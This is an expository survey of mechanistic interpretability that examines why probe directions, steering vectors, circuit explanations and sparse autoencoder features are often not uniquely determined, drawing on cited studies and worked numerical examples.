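Doing nothing also gives an error of 13.7, so the direction that read the year best had no useful effect. The reading errors make least squares look better than it is, because Emneby and colleagues measured them on the examples used for fitting. With 8,000 examples and 4,096 weights, least squares would explain about half the variance of even a random property. Emneby and colleagues also chose the ridge penalty by how well it worked in the interventions. Even the best direction left a typical error of about 2.5 decades.

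Sampling noise isn't the whole explanation. In a small transformer that predicts sequences from a simple random process, Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Least squares again read the target best but failed in the interventions, where its error was 0.214, compared with 0.002 for ridge. Quiet directions can evidently carry real information about a property without affecting the output.

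A probe's direction also depends on its training examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* refits each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. For the least similar pair of refits, the median cosine was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference. Any two refits shared three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on separate questions would probably be less similar.

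### Does the best probe steer best?

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the filter and the mean difference in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Their directions have the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

which approaches the mean difference as λ grows. A stronger push usually has more effect on everything, so they compared all directions at the strength that changed next-token probabilities on neutral text by the same amount.

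For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction at the main layer was always closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. In a wider sweep over layers, it was at least as close in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, a mild criterion because it allows ties. The exact position of the best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for probing and steering.

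Earlier studies found similar results. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports that intervening along mean differences affected a model's answers more than intervening along trained probes. Sadeghi and Becker also cite 2025 work by Wu and colleagues, in which the two kinds of direction detected concepts equally well but had different effects on steering.

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to prefer the mean difference when nobody knows how the later layers read a concept. It assumes only that these layers use some weighted sum that is higher, on average, when the concept is present. The mean difference is the only direction that raises every such sum. In the example with shared noise, the sum x₁ + 2x₂ is on average 1 higher when the property is present, yet adding the probe (1, −0.9)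 lowers it by 0.8. Adding the mean difference is guaranteed to raise the sum, but the increase may be tiny.

The mean difference isn't always the best direction for steering. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, with GPT-4o as the judge. Directions from regression produced better translations than the mean difference did. For translation between human languages, all methods did about equally well.

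Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that detection directions can steer at all, and they draw a hypothetical case in which one couldn't. To add numbers to their drawing, suppose English sentences lie at (t, 0) and their Chinese translations at (t + 3, 1), with t between 0 and 10. The second coordinate separates the languages perfectly, but translating a sentence requires adding (3, 1), which is 72 degrees away from that axis. The two languages overlap when projected onto (3, 1). The paper leaves the link between detection and steering in real models as an open question.

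### The set of vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath derive a further ambiguity that doesn't involve probes. Let o(h) be the model's output scores and J the Jacobian of the later layers, which holds each score's response to each entry of h. For a small push,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Another vector v′ has the same first-order effect as v if Jv′ = Jv, or J(v′ − v) = 0. The vectors with the same effect are v + u, where u is any vector in the null space of J, the set of vectors that J maps to zero. This space has d − r dimensions, where r is the rank of J. For example, if the later layers depend on only the first two of three coordinates, then (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, c) have the same effect for any c. Changing the axes doesn't remove this ambiguity, because J becomes JD⁻¹ and v becomes Dv, which leaves Jv the same.

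J differs from prompt to prompt, however, and u must have no effect on any prompt. Suppose the later layers read the first coordinate on one prompt and the sum of both coordinates on another. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have equal effects on the first prompt, but (1, 1) has twice the effect of (1, 0) on the second. Equal behaviour on the tested prompts therefore shows equivalence only for those prompts. Larger values of α can also reveal differences that the first-order approximation leaves out.

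In a language model, the exact null space is probably small, because the residual stream passes v's contribution on to the unembedding, which usually responds to every dimension. A final RMSNorm removes changes that affect only the length of the final state, but the direction at an earlier layer that causes such a change generally varies with the prompt.

Many more steering vectors can have the same effect if one measures only a single quantity, such as a sentiment score. That score has one gradient g, and moving perpendicular to g has no first-order effect on it. Even orthogonal steering vectors can have equal effects. If g is (1, 0), the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both raise the score by 1. In d dimensions, up to 1/c² orthogonal unit vectors can all have a cosine of c with g, or up to 100 when c = 0.1. A large set of orthogonal vectors that produce the same behaviour may therefore all act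 through their components along one direction.

### Testing equivalence on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for equivalent steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they averaged the state differences over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get v, then added random vectors of length 1 orthogonal to v. Pretrained classifiers scored the models' text with and without the added vector, on 100 new prompts in the main test.

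They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| v with and without a random orthogonal vector, 10 vectors | 0.06 to 0.19, depending on trait and model |
| The same with 50 vectors | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| v and the main direction of variation | At most 0.25 |
| v with and without an orthogonal vector, on familiar prompts, new topics and new genres | Up to about 0.7 |

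With 100 independent outputs per condition, chance would produce an average effect size of about 0.11, so the ten-vector test found no clear difference. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't dispute that steering works, but they conclude that a steering vector's effect on behaviour can't show that the vector represents a concept.

Adding a random orthogonal vector is a weak test, because v + v⊥ still contains all of v. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is also nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so almost any steering vector would pass, even in a model where a single direction controlled the trait. A stronger test would be to search for the orthogonal vector that changes the behaviour most, or for a vector that contains little of v but has the same effect.

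The comparison with the main direction of variation comes closer to this, since its cosine with v ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. But even two vectors that point in largely opposite directions will look equivalent if neither has much effect. Interpreting these numbers therefore requires a baseline, which is the effect of v compared with no steering, in the same units.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements of the output scores count against equivalence. Adding v⊥, an orthogonal vector as long as v, moved Qwen's next-token scores 85% to 105% as far as v did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far. They emphasise that adding v⊥ moved the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length did, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73 between the two effects. This is expected even without a null space, because replacing v changes the state √2 times as much as adding v⊥ does. If all directions mattered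 equally, the ratio would be near 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower because v moved its scores more than v⊥ did.

The estimate of the null space is also indirect. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which the states of 200 prompts varied noticeably, and found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. But 200 states can't vary in more than 199 directions, and changing a state along a direction without variation can still affect the output. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions without noticeable variation lie in the null space of J.

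They attribute the effect sizes near 0.7, which occurred for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts, to greater variance in the classifiers' scores. Greater variance should lower Cohen's d, which divides by the standard deviation. The null-space argument is sound, but the experiments mainly show that trait classifiers barely respond to most random directions.

### Many explanations of one small network

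The same problem arises for whole explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't.

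Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could act as each intermediate gate. A group passed if changing its activations always had the same effect on the output as changing the gate's value in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect assignments, with at least one for each algorithm, so passing the intervention test didn't determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

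Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more logic functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from small added noise, so the data place few constraints on what a neuron might mean. Many of the circuits counted probably differ by connections that hardly matter. The counts fall with more functions, which suggests that richer tasks leave fewer valid circuits. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that large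 language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

### When a unique explanation is unnecessary

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation needs only to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. By this standard, a steering vector that makes a chatbot more polite is good enough if it works on the conversations the chatbot will have, even though other vectors would work too.

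This argument is convincing as long as the direction is used in conditions like those in which it was tested. Suppose a developer deletes one direction from every state so that the model can't use a patient's sex in a medical decision. If another direction carries the same information, the model may still use it. Or suppose two probes for dishonest answers agree on all the training examples because the dishonest answers were always worded hesitantly. The probes will disagree about a confidently worded lie, so at most one of them can be right about it. In both cases, whether the method works depends on which of the apparently equivalent directions is chosen.

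### Checking a direction before interpreting it

The simplest way to check whether the examples determine a direction is to refit it on resampled data. Using separate halves of the examples is a stricter test than using overlapping samples, and splitting by topic or source can expose correlated properties that a random split leaves in place. Varying the regularisation also helps. If the direction changes greatly while the accuracy stays the same, the examples don't determine it.

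Comparing the refits requires a stated inner product. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, note that the training objective doesn't fix the ordinary dot product, although they argue that gradient descent can make it meaningful. For two probes, a natural alternative is the correlation between their scores,

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂),

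where Σ is now the covariance of all the states. It is the same in any axes. If two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but a score correlation of 0.9. For two steering vectors, one can compare their effects, Jv₁ and Jv₂, over many prompts, after subtracting the average score from each so that a shift common to all tokens doesn't count. Both comparisons depend on the chosen prompts, so they should include some from outside the training set.

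An intervention also needs new prompts, and several controls:

- no steering, to show how large the effect is
- a random vector with the same side effect on neutral text
- the opposite vector, −v, which should reverse a first-order effect
- a broad measure of the output as well as the score for the property, because two vectors can match on one score and differ in everything else.

Sometimes the refits give different directions that all lie in a small subspace. If three refits give (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.7, 0) and (0, 1, 0), no single direction is stable, but all three lie in the plane of the first two coordinates. The interpreter should then report the plane. Beaglehole and colleagues' method allows for this by extracting several directions for one concept.

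Principal angles measure how closely two such subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If all the angles are zero, the subspaces coincide. In Emneby and colleagues' small transformer, the larger angle between the plane trained on interventions and the least-squares plane was 89.8 degrees. For the ridge plane, it was 28.9 degrees. These angles also depend on the inner product, so it must be stated.

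A subspace should pass the same tests as a single direction when we refit it on new data and intervene by replacing the state's whole component within it. If each refit adds another dimension, the examples don't determine a subspace either. The interpreter can then report how accurately a probe predicts the property, but not where in the space the model represents it.

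## Splitting a point into more directions than there are dimensions

A probe can only test for a property that someone has already named. To find out what else a point contains, researchers try to split it into a sum of features, each with its own direction and strength. They usually assume there are more features than dimensions, so the directions form a dictionary instead of a basis, and many different lists of coefficients can give the same point.

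### Superposition

Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This is called interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. With five features and two dimensions, if the features were active on most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. If they were rarely active, it stored extra features along overlapping directions. A version without a ReLU at the output never stored extra features.

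The ReLU's role is easiest to see when two features share a single number. Let h = f₁ − f₂, where neither feature can be negative, and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 0, then h is 3 and the readings are 3 and 0, which is correct. If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 2, then h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, both wrong. The readings are wrong only when both features are active, and if each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, that happens on one input in 10,000. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a purely linear readout would leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

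It is less clear how much superposition large models have. The usual evidence is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Shi and colleagues note that such neurons also appear when features at right angles to one another are merely rotated away from the neuron axes.

### Three directions in a plane

Take three directions of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

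They sum to zero, so we can subtract any multiple of d₁ + d₂ + d₃ from a description without moving the point. The point 2d₁ + d₂, which is (1.5, 0.87), therefore has the coefficients (2 − c, 1 − c, −c) for every number c. Most of these lists use all three directions. Three of them use only two:

- c = 0 gives 2d₁ + d₂
- c = 1 gives d₁ − d₃
- c = 2 gives −d₂ − 2d₃.

A sparse code is a list of coefficients with few nonzero entries. Three codes tie for the sparsest here. If we also require that no coefficient be negative, which makes sense if a feature can only be present or absent, only the first code remains.

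Other reasonable rules can give different results. A common one minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero coefficients, because the sum is much easier to minimise. The three codes have sums of 3, 2 and 3, so the result is d₁ − d₃ if negative coefficients are allowed and 2d₁ + d₂ if they aren't.

Any such rule is an assumption about the model. The coefficients (3, 2, 1) also give the same point, and if the network had all three features active at those strengths, the sparsest code would be wrong. Shi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which all three features are equally active and the result is the zero vector, the same as when none are active.

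### When the sparsest code is unique

Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics for recovering sparse lists from few measurements, has two classical guarantees for the case where we know the dictionary.

The first guarantee uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If two different codes with k active directions each give the same point, their difference is a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero. This is impossible if 2k is less than the spark, so a point has at most one code with fewer than spark/2 active directions. In the example, any two directions are independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers codes with one active direction.

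Computing the spark of a large dictionary is hopeless, because it involves checking an enormous number of combinations. The second guarantee needs only the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. Suppose a weighted sum of m directions is zero, and scale it so that the largest weight is 1. The dot product of the sum with that direction is 1 plus m − 1 terms, none larger than μ in size. They can cancel the 1 only if (m − 1)μ is at least 1, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. A code is therefore unique if it has fewer than

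(1 + 1/μ)/2

active directions. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so μ is 0.5 in the example and the bound is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Again, only codes with one active direction are safe. The three-way tie shows that the guarantee fails at two.

At realistic sizes, the second guarantee is weak. Any arrangement of 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions includes a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.0154, so the guarantee can never cover more than 33 active directions. A single pair with a cosine of 0.7 lowers the bound to 1.2. These are worst-case results, so codes beyond the bound may still be unique. Shi and colleagues describe a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires every sparse code to have about the same length as the point it describes. Suitable random dictionaries satisfy it with many more active directions. Applying this result to a trained network requires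 evidence that the network's feature directions also satisfy the property.

### Learning the dictionary from the points

Nobody knows a trained network's dictionary in advance, so dictionary learning has to find both the directions and the codes from a large sample of points.

We can always renumber the directions, or double one direction and halve its coefficients, without changing any feature's contribution to any point. If coefficients can be negative, we can also reverse a direction and flip the signs of its coefficients. Researchers fix the scale by giving every direction a length of 1, and they deal with the order by matching features before they compare two dictionaries.

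Other ambiguities are more serious. Suppose the true features are "blue", with direction (1, 0), and "square", with direction (0, 1), and both are active on every input at strengths between 1 and 2. The directions (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5 describe all the resulting points equally well, using two nonnegative coefficients for each point. These coefficients sum to about 25% less than those of the true features, so a penalty on the sum would favour the wrong pair. A single input that is blue but not square would rule out the wrong pair, which can't describe (1, 0) without a negative coefficient.

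### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the usual tool for learning a dictionary at scale. Its encoder turns a state h into a code z, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate state:

z = ReLU(Wh + c) and ĥ = Dz + b.

The columns of D are the dictionary directions. In the original version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z),

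averaged over many tokens, where a larger λ gives sparser codes. The popular TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of each code.

The directions' length is fixed at 1. Otherwise, making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller would lower the penalty without changing ĥ, as Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*.

Even with the right dictionary, the encoder may miss the sparsest code. It computes each coefficient with one weighted sum and one threshold, but the right weights for a feature can depend on which other features are active. In the plane, the dot product with (1, 0.58) gives the correct coefficient of d₁ whenever d₂ is the other active direction, such as 2 for the point 2d₁ + d₂. For 2d₁ + d₃, it gives 1 instead of 2, and the correct weights are (1, −0.58). No single row of W gives the correct coefficient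 in both cases. Using d₁, d₂ and d₃ as the rows also fails, because the point 2d₁ + d₂ gets the code (1.5, 0, 0), which omits d₂.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of this on artificial data built from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions. They trained SAEs from different seeds, matched their features and compared the codes for the same points. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. With SAEs that allow negative coefficients, the encoders' codes had an overlap of 0.49, which rose to 0.91 when a standard search algorithm computed the codes from the same learned dictionaries. Most of the disagreement between runs therefore came from the encoders rather than the dictionaries.

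### How many features return with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched the features of two SAEs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

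Only 30% of features were shared across seeds for SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

The matches aren't coincidences, because among 33,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. But a threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees. If one run found the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another found the same pair turned by 45 degrees, the rule would count both features as shared. The true agreement on individual directions may therefore be lower than 30%.

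TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with a penalty on the coefficients, even at the same sparsity. The overlap fell with more features in the dictionary or more active features per token, and rose with longer training. Earlier studies had found over 90% overlap on GPT-2, but Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and were trained with the penalty.

Features without a partner can still look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict quite accurately where the feature was active. Yet the most similar feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. Features found with more seeds have more accurate descriptions on average, but a convincing description is only weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

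### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

When a feature of one SAE doesn't appear in a second, the second may have missed the information or divided it up differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with that feature's direction was at least 0.7.

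The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the rule ignores the encoder, and the model and layer are different. About half of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
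|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK, trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Each unstable feature had little effect on its own. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the stable ones still harmed reconstruction of the states and next-token prediction far more. Descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable features.

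The unstable features were more reproducible as a group than individually. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features explained other runs' unstable features nearly as well as those runs' own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often produce different sets of axes for the same subspace.

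They showed that this mechanism can work in an artificial dictionary with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the subspace much better than chance.

The evidence is less decisive for GPT-2 because the shared subspace is large. Its effective dimension is 59% to 65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable features. Any two subspaces that each fill 62% of a space must share at least 24% of its dimensions, so some agreement is unavoidable. Part of the gap between 62% and 80% may also come from there being fewer unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism need not explain every unstable feature.

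With more training, the unstable share of features fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. In a GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all the stability disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. The stable features therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned.

### Larger dictionaries split features

Besides the seed, researchers must choose how many features the dictionary will have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether larger SAEs approach a canonical set of features, which would be unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

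Some transplanted features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction. These mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature already in its dictionary, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Other features made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already contained the same information and adding them duplicated it. These features helped only when they replaced their counterparts. Some were narrower versions of a single feature in the smaller SAE, a pattern known as feature splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's features.

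Sparsity explains why a larger dictionary would combine features. If objects come in three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with one feature for each colour and shape has six features, two of which are active for each object. An SAE with room for nine can instead give each combination, such as "blue square", its own feature, so only one is active for each object. These combined features are more specific than the original six but no more basic.

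Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE to test whether its features could be divided. The second SAE had 2,304 features and split a direction for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". According to Shi and colleagues, it used about four parts per direction and explained 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of it unexplained. The test also used only the first SAE's decoder weights, so it doesn't establish that GPT-2 itself computes "Einstein" from those parts.

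Dorrell explains that splitting follows from the objective. Suppose a network represents a dog as (1, 0) and a labrador as (1, 1), so the first axis stands for "dog" and the second for "labrador". If the dictionary contains these two axis directions, a labrador needs the coefficients 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. If we replace the second direction with (1, 1)/√2, a labrador needs only one coefficient, about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly, but the second has a lower penalty, and its "dog" feature is inactive on labradors. Researchers call this absorption. Dorrell proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is, so even an ideal SAE would break up a perfect hierarchy in the network's representations.

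Splitting also has no natural end. Dorrell shows that, with enough features, the best dictionary can assign a separate direction to every ray of data. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 directions scored better on the SAE objective than the best dictionary of two directions. Finding finer features in a larger SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network has them.

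### What an identifiable autoencoder requires

Two SAEs with the same dictionary of directions can still give a point different codes. In the plane, one encoder could describe (1.5, 0.87) as 2d₁ + d₂ and another as d₁ − d₃, if negative coefficients are allowed. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder that meets a given error limit has an alternative that rebuilds the points just as accurately with different active features.

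They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. They prove that this holds under four conditions:

- Both SAEs rebuild almost every point with a small error.
- Directions that are active on either of two typical inputs are nearly independent. More exactly, any weighted sum of them has about the same length as its list of coefficients.
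- The active features occur in enough combinations. Any given feature is sometimes the only one that two inputs share, and any two features sometimes occur apart.
- For each combination, the coefficients vary enough to fill a region instead of, say, a line.

The earlier examples violate two of these conditions. In the plane, the code (1, 1, 1) has length 1.73 but maps to zero, so the second condition fails if such combinations occur. "Blue" and "square" violate the third because they are always active together.

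The second condition is weaker than the classical one, which covers every possible combination of features, including those that never occur. This makes it possible to estimate from data and to encourage during training. Nelson and colleagues added a penalty for it, allowed negative coefficients, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that corrects its code over five steps. On artificial data, the full version raised the overlap between codes from 0.11 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.997. The results on Pythia 160M were less impressive:

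| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also with the penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also with the five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The version with the lowest error also had the lowest overlap, although its coefficients differed less than TopK's. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is informative only when errors are small. An error of 0.148 is much larger than the 0.001 on the simplest artificial data. Nelson and colleagues attribute the result to training, which may reach different solutions even when a better one exists.

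Other methods are designed to improve stability directly. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports much better agreement between seeds for SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, and the improvement appears early in training. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that archetypal SAEs, which keep each direction within the range of the data, had seemed very stable because all the runs started from the same dictionary and therefore agreed before training began. Constraining the directions this way did not make runs with different starting points converge any faster.

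### Useful conventions or the model's own features?

Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a practical way to divide up the space, rather than as the list of features the model uses. On this view, the choice of dictionary depends on the task, so Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes. Agreement between dictionaries falls as they grow, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger SAEs were converging on a fixed list. If some features are curved and a dictionary covers them with many directions, there may be no single right choice of those directions.

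Nelson and colleagues think better methods could do more, and argue that two different candidate mechanisms can't both be the true one. The artificial data partly support them, since an SAE that fails to find the planted features can often be fixed. The contrast between trained and untrained GPT-2 also suggests there is something to find.

Greater stability alone isn't enough to decide between these views. Principal component analysis returns the same directions on every run of the same data, but people don't conclude from this that the directions are the model's features. The SAE with the penalty had almost no unstable features, but Dorrell shows that such a penalty can itself force a particular way of dividing the data, so the stability may come from the method.

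Agreement between methods that make different assumptions would be better evidence. If SAEs with a sparsity penalty, TopK SAEs and methods that build in a hierarchy all found the same features at many dictionary sizes, the features would be hard to explain as products of one objective. These methods should also recover planted features from artificial data that shares properties of real states, such as correlated and nested features.

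Interventions could provide evidence that doesn't depend on any dictionary's objective. Suppose every run finds the same subspace but gives it different axes. If later neurons respond to changes along one of these axes but not to changes in the rest of the subspace, then that direction has a distinct role in the network's computation. If the axes from every run predict the effects of interventions equally well, choosing among them is a convention. The answer may well differ from feature to feature. For now, it seems reasonable to treat the features that appear with nearly every seed as candidates for directions the model uses, and the rest as one possible description of a subspace the runs share.

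### A stability check

The following check is for a practitioner who wants to base a claim on a particular SAE feature.

1. *Train several SAEs with the same data and settings but different seeds, and confirm that their starting weights differ.* This is also worth checking for published SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, a large public collection, that all its SAEs started from the same seed.
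2. *Scale the decoder directions to length 1 and find the best match for the feature in each run.* Suppose the best cosines in five other runs are 0.93, 0.91, 0.65, 0.88 and 0.94. At a threshold of 0.7, the feature reappears in four runs out of five. At 0.9, it reappears in three. The result should include both, since 0.7 can hide a large rotation.
3. *Compare when the matched features are active.* Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that a direction can match a known feature with a cosine above 0.9 and yet never be active when the feature is present. This happened for 2 of 22 features in a well-trained toy SAE and for 17 of 22 in a poor one. The overlap of active tokens would reveal such a case.
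4. *If the feature doesn't return, look for its subspace.* Take the few closest directions in another run and calculate how much of the feature's squared length lies in their span. The direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the three axes, so it fails the match, but it lies entirely in their span. Random directions and other features need the same calculation as a baseline, because a span of many directions captures a good part of almost anything.
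5. *Remove or strengthen the feature in each run and measure the model's output.* Matched features should have similar effects. For an unstable feature, the comparison should use the whole subspace from step 4.
6. *Repeat the matching on a copy of the model with random weights.* If as many features return there, the check is measuring the SAE or the input data, not what the model learned.

At the usual 95% confidence level, a feature that returns in five runs out of five could still have a true return rate of only 55%, and ten out of ten raises that lower bound only to 74%. Showing that a feature returns at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes in a row. For most purposes, five to ten runs are enough to expose a feature that depends on the seed, which is usually the more important finding. A claim about the whole dictionary should also be tested on at least one larger and one smaller SAE,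 since a feature can return with every seed at one size and split at the next.

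## Giving coordinates to features that lie on curves

A dictionary describes each feature by one direction and a strength, which suits a property that can be absent, weak or strong. The days of the week don't fit this pattern. If we put Monday at 0 on a straight axis and Sunday at 6, they end up furthest apart, even though Monday comes right after Sunday.

Placing the days of the week around a circle puts each day between the day before it and the day after it. If Monday is day 0 and day k is at an angle of 360k/7 degrees, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday then have the same coordinate on the horizontal axis. Tilting the axis separates those two days, but every straight axis gives some pairs of points on the full circle the same coordinate, because a line perpendicular to the axis usually cuts the circle twice.

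### Why one number can't cover a circle

Two numbers describe any point in the plane. Describing position around the circle with a single number is harder. The angle is the obvious choice, but it jumps from just under 360 degrees to 0 where the circle closes. If we let the angle continue past 360 instead, each point has more than one angle, so 10 and 370 degrees are the same point.

No cleverer choice avoids this. Let c(θ) be any coordinate that varies continuously around the circle, and compare opposite points:

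d(θ) = c(θ) − c(θ + 180°).

After half a turn, the two terms swap places, so d changes sign. Because d is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, which means two opposite points have the same coordinate.

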